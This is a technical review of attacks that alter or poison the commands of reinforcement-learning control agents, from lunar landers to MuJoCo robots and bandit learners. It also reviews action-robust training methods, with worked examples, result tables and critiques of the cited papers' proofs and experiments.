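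The attacks revealed which actuators matter most. On both kinds of lander, most of the attack budget went to the main engine, and on the DDQN Bipedal Walker, the left hip received more than any other joint in most episodes. A designer who can protect only one actuator could run the attack first to choose which one.

### An attacker without the network

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the attacker know the network's weights. The attacker instead needs a working copy of the agent and its environment, or a good substitute, and must be able to read and alter the commands. The attack is also targeted, meaning the attacker wants to bring the agent to a chosen place, whereas the earlier attacker only wanted to lower its reward.

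The attacker trains a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the changes $\delta_t$, treating the victim and its surroundings together as the environment. This agent is rewarded according to how much closer the victim gets to the attacker's goal, and penalized if the victim reaches its own. Training it takes much more computation than following a gradient, but the attacker can do it in advance. The victim's network wouldn't help much here anyway, because it encodes only which commands are good for the victim's goal.

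The victims were two simulated robots, Point and the harder-to-steer Car, that drive to randomly placed goals. Victims and attackers each trained for five million steps. One version of the attacker observed the victim's sensor readings and commands, and the other observed only the commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of goals the victim reached per 1,000-step episode when the victim's and attacker's goals were at least 0.5 apart.

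| Robot | What the attacker observes | Attacker's goals reached | Victim's own goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Sensors and commands | 6.22 | 2.66 |
| Point | Commands only | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Car | Sensors and commands | 1.46 | 3.62 |
| Car | Commands only | 5.46 | 4.74 |

Surprisingly, the attacker that saw only the commands did better on both robots than the one that also saw the sensor readings. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain the information the attacker needs and that the sensor readings act as noise during learning. An attacker can always ignore a sensor, so the result must reflect how hard the attack was to learn. Learning was unreliable, with only two of the five command-only attackers making early progress against Car.

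The group then trained 15 more victims on the Car task to find out why some resisted. Those that often sent the most extreme commands, −1 or 1, were harder to steer, probably because extreme commands are harder to reverse. An attacker who can shift a command by at most 1 can turn 0.3 into −0.7 and reverse the robot, but can only bring 1 down to 0. Against false observations, by contrast, smooth policies do better. On real machines, constantly switching a motor between full forward and full reverse also wears it out.

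### Training under attack

*Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* uses the myopic attack as a training exercise. The aim is a policy, with network weights $\theta$, that does well under the worst permitted change:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta_t\| \le b} R(s_t,\, a_t+\delta_t)\Big]$$

At every training step, the simulated attacker computes a change to the command based on the agent's current policy, the lander carries out the altered command, and PPO updates the policy as usual. Tan and colleagues used an attack budget of 1 and trained seven agents for 15,000 episodes with each way of measuring the budget. Rewards levelled off after about 4,500 episodes with $\ell_1$ and about 9,000 with $\ell_2$, which spreads the attack over both engines.

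They then tested these agents and an ordinary one, with and without the attack. On the paper's scale, 2.5 to 3.0 means the lander touches down and shuts off its engines, 1.0 to 2.5 means it lands but leaves an engine running, and anything lower means it crashes or flies away.

| Agent | Average score without attack | Average score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_1$ attack | 2.21 | 0.74 |
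| Trained under $\ell_1$ attack | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ attack | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Trained under $\ell_2$ attack | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Training recovered all of the score lost to the $\ell_1$ attack and most of the score lost to the $\ell_2$ attack, but it also lowered the $\ell_2$ agents' scores without an attack. Both trained groups did slightly better under attack than without it, though the differences are smaller than the spread of the scores. Tan and colleagues think the attack led agents to discover better ways of landing. A simpler explanation is that the attack was present at every step of training, so these agents had never flown an unaltered lander.

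The attack in this experiment is weaker than the formula suggests. Tan's attacker estimates how bad a command is from the probability that the policy gives it. The policy's output is a Gaussian distribution, which is symmetric about its mean, so the attacker pushes each engine's command further from the mean in whichever direction it already lay. Whether this increases or reduces thrust is a matter of chance, whereas a deliberate attacker would prefer one or the other.

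Such an attacker could do far more damage with the same budget. Subtracting 1 from any main-engine command between −1 and 1 gives zero or less, which turns the engine off. As long as the agent's commands stay within that range, the attacker could therefore keep the engine off throughout the descent, and training cannot teach a lander to brake without it. The score of 2.39 shows that the agent can handle the myopic attack, but not that it can handle every attack with a budget of 1.

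Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues also tried three adversarial training schemes against their targeted attack. Two failed: training victim and attacker together from scratch, and training a new victim against an experienced attacker. In the third, which worked, they took a victim that could already drive and trained it further against a fixed attacker. Under attack, the extra training reduced the number of the attacker's goals that the victim reached per episode from 10.82 to 6.04, and raised the number of its own goals from 0.96 to 5.72. Without an attack, the victim reached 9.44 of its own goals, down 18% from 11.5.

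These averages combine successes with failures. The group had picked five victims on which the attack worked, and further training made three of them robust, even against newly trained attackers, which are a harder test than the original attacker. The other two remained vulnerable. The paper suggests that the attack may have been so strong that those two had too few good experiences to learn from, and proposes starting with weak attacks and gradually strengthening them.

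### Can anyone defend against these attacks?

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues speculated in 2019 that a drop in expected reward might reveal the attack, but that an agent would struggle to reduce the damage because the changes "are independent of the agent's policy". They thought an agent had a better chance of learning to counter false observations. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports this as speculation that the attacks "cannot be defended". Yet the survey's table of defences includes both of the group's training experiments.

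The argument from independence is partly right, because no policy can shrink a change that an attacker makes at the motor. But the agent can still leave itself more room for error or correct the result at the next step. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the agent tends to counteract each change because it still observes the true state, which makes a targeted attack on commands harder than one on observations. Members of the same group also made the argument from independence within a year of that paper.

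The claim becomes true when the budget is large enough. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the attacker can change each by up to 2, the attacker can turn any command into any other, so what the agent sends makes no difference. The agent can lose control well before that point, since half that budget is enough to keep the lander's engine off. A defence is possible only if the attacker leaves the agent enough influence over the plant. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 refute the general claim but don't establish how much influence is enough.

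The two training experiments also don't show that robustness carries over to other attacks. Tan and colleagues tested their agents only on the attack used in training and left other attacks to future work. They did not try the look-ahead attack, which their own group had found more damaging. Neither experiment included an attacker who blocks commands or holds a motor at a fixed setting. The survey warns that most defences work only against the type of attack they were designed for, and cites Vinitsky and colleagues, who argue that an agent trained against a single adversary will fail against a different one.

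*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that an agent that withstands false observations may still fail when an attacker alters its commands. It proposes treating both attacks as changes to the agent's policy, since either one makes the agent behave as if it were following a different policy. An agent that could withstand any such change, up to some limit, would be safe from both attacks, although the paper concentrates on false observations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which cites the 2019 attacks, still calls robustness to altered commands "less explored" than robustness to false observations.

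## Training a policy for the worst command

Tan and colleagues hardened their lander against one attack, but a different attack may still succeed. A more ambitious approach is to specify every change an attacker may make to a command, then look for the policy that earns the most reward under the worst of those changes. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) developed this approach for two kinds of interference in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*.

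### Replacing and blending

In both of their models, the agent chooses a command $a$, an adversary chooses a command $b$ from the same range, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power. In the replacement model, the adversary's command sometimes takes the place of the agent's:

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ b & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

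In the blending model, the motor always executes a mixture of the two:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent sends 0.5 and the adversary sends 1. Under replacement, the motor applies 0.5 nine times in ten and 1 the rest of the time. Under blending, it applies 0.55 every time. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to someone suddenly pushing a robot, and blending to a constant force, such as the pull of extra weight.

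Blending amounts to adding $\delta = \alpha(b - a)$ to the command. If commands run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can shift a command of 0 by at most 0.1, but can lower a command of 1 by up to 0.2.

The value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected reward against the adversary $\bar\pi$ that hurts it most, so the best policy solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\bar\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \tilde a_t)\Big]$$

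This is a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses. In general the best strategy in such a game may be random, as in rock-paper-scissors. The replacement model is an exception. Its best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing $a$ now and facing the adversary from the next step on. The agent's command appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second, so neither player has to guess what the other will do. The agent can always send the command with the highest $Q$, which means that some deterministic policy is optimal.

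The formula also shows that the agent's caution comes from the effect of interference on later steps. At the present step it maximises $Q$, as an ordinary agent would. Suppose one command earns 1 and leaves the conveyor belt close to jamming, while a second earns 0.9 and leaves it running safely. In either state the best next command is worth 10, but the worst is worth 0 near the jam and 8 in the safe state. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the state near the jam has value $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$ and the safe state has value $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 = 9.8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first command is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$ and the second $0.9 + 0.9 \times 9.8 = 9.72$, so the agent chooses the second. An ordinary agent would value them at 10 and 9.9 and choose the first.

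In this model, the adversary replaces each command with probability $\alpha$, independently at each step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance that it replaces all of the next five commands is 1 in 100,000. An attacker who has taken over the motor drive controls every command. One who can alter only a tenth of the commands would concentrate those changes at the worst moment, such as the last second before a landing. The best policy under random replacement may perform poorly against either attacker.

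### Random commands and attackers who read them

In the blending model, the agent's and adversary's choices cannot be separated, because their commands act on the motor together. Tessler and colleagues give an example in which a deterministic policy is not optimal. It has one state, commands run from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the executed command, so the agent does best when that command is as far from zero as possible in either direction.

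Take $\alpha = 0.2$. If the agent always sends 1, the adversary sends −1, the motor executes $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the reward is 0.36. No deterministic policy can guarantee more. Now let the agent toss a coin and send either 1 or −1. The motor executes $0.8 + 0.2b$ or $-0.8 + 0.2b$, and the average reward is

$$\tfrac12(0.8 + 0.2b)^2 + \tfrac12(-0.8+0.2b)^2 = 0.64 + 0.04\,b^2$$

Choosing between its two commands by coin toss guarantees the agent a reward of at least 0.64, nearly double what it could guarantee without the toss. This works because an adversary's push that hurts one command helps the other.

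The random policy's advantage depends on the adversary choosing $b$ without seeing how the coin landed. An actuator attacker who reads the command first would answer 1 with −1 and −1 with 1, and the reward would be 0.36 every time. So the blending model can overestimate the value of a random policy under an actuator attack. Reading the command doesn't help the attacker under replacement, because the agent's command has no effect on the steps that the adversary controls.

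### The link to robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process is an older way to plan for an uncertain plant. The designer lists a set of possible models of the plant, called the uncertainty set, and seeks the policy with the best result under the worst model in the set. The replacement model is a special case. If the adversary would send $b$ in state $s$, the agent in effect faces a plant with the transition probabilities

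$$\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha\, P(s' \mid s,b)$$

and a reward mixed in the same proportions. Each possible adversary corresponds to one such plant, and all of these plants together form the uncertainty set. The set has a convenient property called rectangularity: the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other, so the agent can work out the worst case state by state.

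The designer has to choose only the number $\alpha$, whereas it is often unclear how to choose an uncertainty set for a real machine. However, the approach covers only disturbances that some command could have produced, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle every worst case.

Tessler and colleagues solve the replacement model by updating the agent and the adversary in turn. In each round, the agent finds its best reply to the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the commands that now do the most harm. Each round multiplies the error in the value by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.9 for a full step ($\eta = 1$) and 0.99 for $\eta = 0.1$. Convergence is guaranteed only when both players' values are exact. Tessler and colleagues therefore describe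 their neural-network version as a heuristic, especially for blending, where it searches only deterministic policies even though the best policy may be random.

Tessler and colleagues tested the neural-network version on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They chose the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and reused them on the other tasks with $\alpha = 0.1$. On most tasks, policies trained under either model outperformed an ordinary one when the robot's mass changed or when random commands replaced some of the policy's own. Most also did better with no interference, and they suggest that the adversary acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on fine details. On the pole-balancing task, replacement training did worse than ordinary training. One of their explanations is that too strong an adversary stops the agent from ever solving the task. Random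 commands and changes in mass are also a gentler test than a deliberate attack.

### How much experience robustness takes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, asked how many training episodes an agent needs under the replacement model. Their answer applies to problems with $S$ states, $A$ commands, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return, for small $\epsilon$, their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as

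$$\frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted shortfall takes about four times as many episodes, and doubling the number of commands takes about twice as many.

The amount of data that any algorithm needs for ordinary reinforcement learning has a known lower limit of the same form. Planning for random replacement therefore requires essentially no more data than ignoring it. General methods for two-player games can solve the same problem, but they need $A$ or $H^2$ times as many episodes. On a belt with 11 commands, a factor of $A$ means 11 times as many.

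The algorithm trains in a simulator with no built-in adversary, so it supplies the attacks itself by choosing a harmful command with probability $\alpha$. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each value. With high probability, the pessimistic estimate is a lower bound on the final policy's value under attack, and the gap between the two estimates bounds how far that policy is from optimal. A designer would want these guarantees before connecting a policy to a real motor, but they hold only for the $\alpha$ used in training and do not extend to neural networks or continuous commands.

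### Planning for the worst change at every step

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with continuous commands. Its attacker adds $\delta$ to the command and can change each part by at most $\epsilon$, which here denotes the attack limit. A second agent can be trained to play the attacker, but this requires extra experience and computation. The 2025 method avoids training a second agent by building the attacker into the value function.

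It evaluates a policy $\pi$ with a worst-case Q-function, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, and repeatedly applies the update

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a' + \delta)\Big]$$

The command $a$ is the one the motor executes now. The policy chooses $a'$ at the next state $s'$, and the minimum is over the permitted changes to $a'$, which gives the value under the most damaging one. The $Q_{\text{adv}}$ on the right already includes later attacks, so the attacker plans ahead and will do slightly less damage now to do more later. Each application reduces the gap between the estimate and the true worst-case value to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The method then improves the policy by choosing the commands whose worst permitted alteration has the highest $Q_{\text{adv}}$,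 and starts again.

The paper proves that no round of improvement lowers the worst-case value. It also claims that the rounds converge on the best policy, but its proof swaps the maximum and the minimum without justification, and the squared-reward example shows that their order can matter. Keeping the original order appears to repair the argument. The formula also takes the minimum outside the average over the policy's commands, so for a random policy the formula models an attacker who cannot see which command the policy drew.

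An invented example shows how the calculation changes a policy. Commands range from −1 to 1, the motor cannot exceed this range, and the state never changes. The reward is 1 if the executed command is within 0.05 of 0.9, 0.8 if it is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the guaranteed average reward per step for two policies.

| Interference | Always send 0.9 | Always send 0 |
|---|---|---|
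| None | 1 | 0.8 |
| Any change of up to 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Blending with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Replacement with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.9 | 0.72 |

An ordinary agent learns to send the command 0.9, which earns no reward if an attacker subtracts 0.2. The command 0 earns a fifth less than an unattacked 0.9, but no permitted change reduces that reward. The same is true of every command from −0.3 to 0.3.

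With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated worst-case value of always sending 0 starts at 0, rises to 0.8 and then 1.52, and approaches 8. For the policy that always sends 0.9, $Q_{\text{adv}}(0.9)$ is 1, because it covers the case where 0.9 reaches the motor unaltered on the current step but no later command does. That policy's worst-case value is 0.

Training under the replacement model would leave the agent at 0.9. An adversary who replaces the command can reduce the reward to 0 whatever the agent sends, so the agent does best by collecting the larger reward on the other steps. A designer who expects small errors but trains for occasional replacement would end up with the fragile policy.

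### When no command is safe

Now suppose the reward between −0.5 and 0.5 is 0 as well, so that only commands near 0.9 earn anything. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 from every command keeps the motor at 0.8 or below. No policy, random or deterministic, can then earn any reward. An agent trained under this attack would learn nothing, however long it trained, because every command would earn the same reward.

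Only a more tolerant task or a weaker attacker would help. The agent could safely send 0.9 if the attacker could shift it by no more than 0.05, or if the task tolerated errors of 0.2. A more powerful motor would not be enough against an attacker who reads each command, because a shift of up to 0.2 can push any command out of a band only 0.1 wide.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the same problem with the example of a narrow bridge. An agent that is attacked near the bridge can learn to take another route if there is one. If the bridge is the only route and the attack is strong enough, even a policy designed for that attack cannot cross. Training against the worst case may also make an agent too cautious to try crossing. In a small grid world, the paper's standard robust planner avoided the path to the goal altogether.

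The paper's remedy is to weaken the attack where the agent has little room for error. The designer picks a fraction, such as 0.3, and the training attack must let the agent recover at least that fraction of the gap between the worst-case and unattacked returns. If the best policy could earn 10 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, a return of at least 3 must remain achievable during training. This gives the agent something to learn from, but a real attacker has no reason to hold back, and training against a milder attack does not make the task possible if the full attack makes it impossible.

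### From the formula to a neural network

The 2025 paper combines its worst-case evaluation with two common algorithms, PPO and TD3. TD3 learns a Q-function, called a critic, and uses it to improve a deterministic policy. The robust version also trains a second critic for $Q_{\text{adv}}$. For each update, it searches for the worst $\delta$ by taking 15 to 20 small steps along this critic's gradient.

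During training, the agent sends commands with a little exploration noise, and the simulator carries them out unaltered. The attack exists only in the second critic's calculation. In Tan's training, by contrast, the lander carried out the altered commands. The 2025 approach avoids running attacked steps on the machine, but the critic has to evaluate altered commands that the agent may seldom have tried.

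The policy tries to do well according to both critics. It maximises

$$\omega\, Q(s, \pi(s)) + (1-\omega)\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \pi(s) + \delta^*)$$

where $\delta^*$ is the worst change found and $\omega$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. This is a compromise, and the theorems about worst-case improvement do not cover it. In the earlier example, suppose the flat region pays 0.4 instead of 0.8, and judge each command by its immediate reward. With $\omega = 0.5$, sending 0.9 scores $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$ and sending 0 scores 0.4. The weighted objective prefers 0.9, whose worst case is 0.

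The critics may also pull the network's weights in opposing directions. The paper treats two gradients as conflicting if their dot product is negative, and then removes from each the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

Suppose the policy had only two weights, and the gradients were $(2, 0)$ from the ordinary critic and $(-1, 1)$ from the worst-case critic. Their plain average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which improves ordinary performance but leaves worst-case performance unchanged for a small step. Projection changes the gradients to $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose average, $(0.5, 1)$, improves both. If the original gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, both projections would be zero and the policy would stop changing. The PPO version combines the two scores differently and needs no projection.

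### How well it worked

The experiments covered seven simulated tasks. Each part of a command was scaled from −1 to 1. The attack limit was 0.15 for Ant (a four-legged robot with eight motors), 0.3 for Lunar Lander, and 0.2 for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Bipedal Walker. These attacks were much smaller than those of Lee, Ghadai and colleagues.

The table compares four ways of training with TD3. Each cell gives the average score without an attack, followed by the average under the strongest attack, which used a separate worst-case critic trained for each policy. For the two models of Tessler and colleagues, the table gives the better score in each test.

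| Robot | Ordinary | With random noise | Replacement or blending | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

Training with the worst-case critic gave the highest average score for every robot, both without an attack and under the strongest one, so it did not sacrifice performance in normal conditions. Under the strongest attack, however, its reported error ranges overlapped on all four robots with those of adding random noise to the commands during training, and Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah still lost about three quarters of their score. The advantage was clearer under a weaker attack that used the ordinary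 critic, where Walker2d scored 4,006 with the worst-case critic and 3,189 with noise training.

The PPO version held up better on Hopper, scoring 3,413 without an attack and 2,575 under the strongest one. Ordinary PPO fell from 3,180 to 1,473.

The low scores for replacement and blending are puzzling, because Tessler and colleagues found that both models usually improved on ordinary training even without interference. They built on and compared against DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3. The difference in baselines may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not a drop from 9,745 to 1,461 on HalfCheetah.

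Searching for the worst change slows training. On Walker2d, robust TD3 took 5.41 hours to complete the same number of steps as ordinary TD3 did in 1.87 hours. However, it learned faster per step and matched ordinary TD3's normal score after 2.70 hours. Removing the gradient projection reduced the Hopper score under the weaker critic-based attack from 2,554 to 1,025. Policies did best against attacks of 0.2 when they had trained for changes of 0.2 to 0.25, so a designer needs to know the attacker's limit roughly before training. The paper also assumes that this limit stays constant throughout an episode.

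### Robots trained from stored data

All of these methods let the agent practise in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps, such as logs of an expert operating the machine. This avoids the cost and danger of running an untrained policy on a real robot, but it makes altered commands much harder to deal with.

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested three offline algorithms on simulated legged robots. Their attacker scales the command to each motor:

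$$\tilde a_i = (1 + \delta_i)\, a_i$$

Each $\delta_i$ is fixed for an episode, so a value of −0.3 makes a motor deliver 30% less than commanded throughout. The attack finds harmful values with differential evolution, which starts with random candidates, combines them into new ones, and keeps those that lower the robot's average reward. This search needs many trial episodes but no access to the network's gradients.

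The offline policies were more vulnerable than policies trained through interaction. Suppose an expert keeps the belt at its target speed by sending the motor 0.5, and a fault or an attack then weakens the motor by 30%. The policy now has to send about 0.71, since $0.7 \times 0.71$ is roughly 0.5. But the recordings come from a healthy motor, on which 0.71 would run the belt too fast, so they contain no step in which 0.71 was the right response to a weak motor.

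Offline algorithms also discourage such a response. They tend to overestimate the value of commands that are missing from the data, and the agent cannot try those commands to find out. Many algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded commands. One called TD3+BC subtracts a penalty for the distance between them:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s, \pi(s)) - \|\pi(s) - a\|^2\,\big]$$

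where $a$ is the recorded command. The penalty prevents reckless guesses, but it also pulls the policy back towards 0.5 when it needs to send 0.71. Defences against false observations fit this kind of training better, because they ask the policy to keep sending nearly the same command.

Adding altered commands to the recordings did not significantly help. Ayabe and colleagues argue that the data would have to include commands already adapted to the interference, along with their results, and that such data are usually impractical to collect. For example, a recording of the belt running slowly after a command of 0.5 was weakened doesn't show which command would have compensated.

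Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, therefore added a second stage of training in the simulator. In the first stage, they trained a policy on expert recordings with TD3+BC, which penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones. They then searched for the scalings of the policy's commands that reduced its performance most. In the second stage, they removed the penalty and trained the policy for another million steps, applying one of these scalings with a fixed probability.

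During this stage, the agent stores the command it sent with the result of the altered command, so it learns which commands work on a weakened motor. An attacker can exploit the same mismatch to mislead an agent that is still learning.

The table gives scores without an attack and then under newly generated attacks. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The scaling limit was 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant.

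| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| Simulator only, under attack | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Recordings, then simulator without interference | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
| Recordings, then simulator with random scaling | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Recordings, then simulator under attack | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

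The most striking gain was on Ant, where the policy went from worse than random to nearly expert level under attack. On HalfCheetah, training under attack was only slightly better than training with random scaling. On Hopper, it made the policy almost insensitive to the attack but lowered its normal score by about a quarter.

To reduce this drawback, Ayabe and colleagues adjusted the probability of an attack during training, raising it when the policy's scores improved and lowering it when they fell. After three million steps, the Hopper policy scored 97.5 without an attack and 81.5 with one. But its score without an attack had dropped to 75.0 at two million steps, so performance was less steady during training than the final scores suggest.

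The 2025 paper names two common actuator problems that its method cannot handle without reformulation: delay, which changes when a command takes effect, and saturation, where a motor reaches its maximum and further increases in the command do nothing. Saturation can also keep the policy from compensating for a weakened motor as it has learned to do. If a motor is weakened by 30%, the policy can still get an output of 0.5 by sending 0.71, but an output of 0.9 would require a command of about 1.29, and the maximum command is 1.

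### Attacks beyond the limit

A guarantee against changes of up to 0.2 also covers some delays and blocked commands by accident. If each command arrives one step late, the motor executes the previous one. If the policy is deterministic and its commands never differ by more than 0.2 from one step to the next, the worst-case value already accounts for this delay. The same is true of a brief interruption if the motor drive holds the last command it received. In a longer interruption, the policy's new commands drift away from the held command, and the difference soon exceeds 0.2.

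If the drive stops when it receives no signal, the guarantee holds only while the policy sends commands between −0.2 and 0.2. When the robot is pushing hard to keep its balance, the commands are well outside that range. Even within the range, the guarantee is only of the best result available under attack, which may not keep the robot upright.

An attacker who takes over a single motor also breaks the assumption. The Ant policy trained for changes of up to 0.15 at all eight motors at once. A motor stuck at full power in the wrong direction can change one part of the command by 2, more than 13 times that limit, while the other seven follow their commands exactly. To stay upright, the robot would have to find a new way of walking with those seven motors, and training with small errors across all eight gives it no practice at that.

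## Commands altered while the agent is still learning

In action-robust training, the designer controls the adversaries and can switch them off. A real attacker can also interfere with training. In action poisoning, the attacker replaces some of the learner's commands so that the learner settles on a policy the attacker chose. The attacker can leave once training ends, because the finished policy sends the bad commands by itself.

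### A motor with three settings

Suppose a motor has three settings and the learner only has to find the best one. The rewards are noisy, averaging 1 for high, 0.5 for medium and 0 for low. The attacker wants the learner to settle on medium, so it secretly runs the motor on low whenever the learner chooses high. The learner then records an average reward near 0 for high and concludes that medium is best.

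The attacker can't make low look best this way. Low earns 0 on average and no setting earns less, so no swap can push the averages for high and medium below low's true average. The attacker could instead exchange high and low. The learner would then learn to choose low, but each choice of low would run the motor on high and earn the full reward. The attacker would also have to act at nearly every step.

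Leaving the target setting alone is much cheaper, because the attacker then pays only when the learner tries something else. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, worked out how often this happens for a common learning rule called UCB (upper confidence bound). In round $t$, the learner chooses the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

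where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward on record for that option, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has chosen it, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The second term favours options with little data. With $\sigma = 0.5$, and with medium apparently ahead of high by 0.5, the learner chooses high only about $9 \log t$ times. This comes to 124 times in the first million rounds and 145 in the first ten million.

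Liu and Lai prove that the attacker's cost grows logarithmically even if the attacker must find the worst option from observed rewards. In one simulation with ten options and ten million rounds, the attack led the learner to choose an option worth 0.2 very frequently, although eight others were worth between 0.3 and 1.

The learner can recover from the deception if it keeps learning after the attack ends. In the motor example, if the attack stopped after a million rounds, the learner would try high again within about 120,000 more, earn a reward of about 1, and keep choosing high. A policy that the designer freezes at the end of training cannot recover this way.

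### Why better learners are cheaper to corrupt

Most controllers send a sequence of commands, each of which affects the next state. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) extended the attack to this case. Training consists of $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, which specifies a command for every state and step. The paper defines the attacker's loss as the number of steps at which the learner departs from the target, and the cost as the number of commands the attacker changes.

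An attacker who knows the plant can wait for a departure, then substitute the worst available command. Here "worst" means the lowest value if the learner follows the target afterwards. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between the target's value and the value of the worst command:

$$\Delta = \min_{s,h}\Big[V^\dagger_h(s) - \min_a Q^\dagger_h(s,a)\Big]$$

where $V^\dagger_h$ and $Q^\dagger_h$ are the target policy's value function and Q-function at step $h$. Under this attack, the target is the best policy in the plant that the learner experiences, and every departure costs the learner at least $\Delta$ in expected reward. If its regret in that plant is at most $R$, it can therefore depart at most $R/\Delta$ times on average. With a regret of 1,000 over a million steps and a gap of 0.5, that is 2,000 departures, or 0.2% of the steps. An efficient learner has low regret, so it needs less persuading.

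The attack works only if $\Delta$ is positive, which means that in every state and at every step, some command must be worse than the target's. This is stricter than Liu and Lai's description of the condition, which is that the target must not be the worst policy. A target that chooses the worst command in a single state violates the condition, however good its other commands are.

### An attacker who has to learn too

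The paper's main attack, LCB-H, is black-box. The attacker sees the states, commands and rewards, but starts with no knowledge of the plant or the learner's algorithm. To find the worst commands, the attacker has to estimate what happens when the target policy runs normally after a bad command.

When the learner departs from the target, the attacker therefore substitutes the command that seems worst with probability $1/H$, and the target's own command otherwise. Suppose $H = 10$ and the learner departs at every step. After a bad command at the first step, the attacker substitutes the target's command at all nine remaining steps with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%. The attacker bases its estimates on these episodes, giving them extra weight to make up for the episodes that went differently. Among the bad commands, it picks the one with the lowest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that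 also encourages trying commands with little data.

With probability at least $1 - 4p$, the cost and loss satisfy

$$\text{cost} \le \text{loss} \le \frac{H\big(R + 2H^2\sqrt{R\log(1/p)}\big)}{\Delta} + \frac{307\,S A H^4 \log(2SATH/p)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of commands. The first term is the price of persuading the learner, and the second is the price of finding the worst commands. The attacker's substitutions change as the estimates improve, so the learner faces a plant that keeps changing. $R$ here is a bound on dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode separately.

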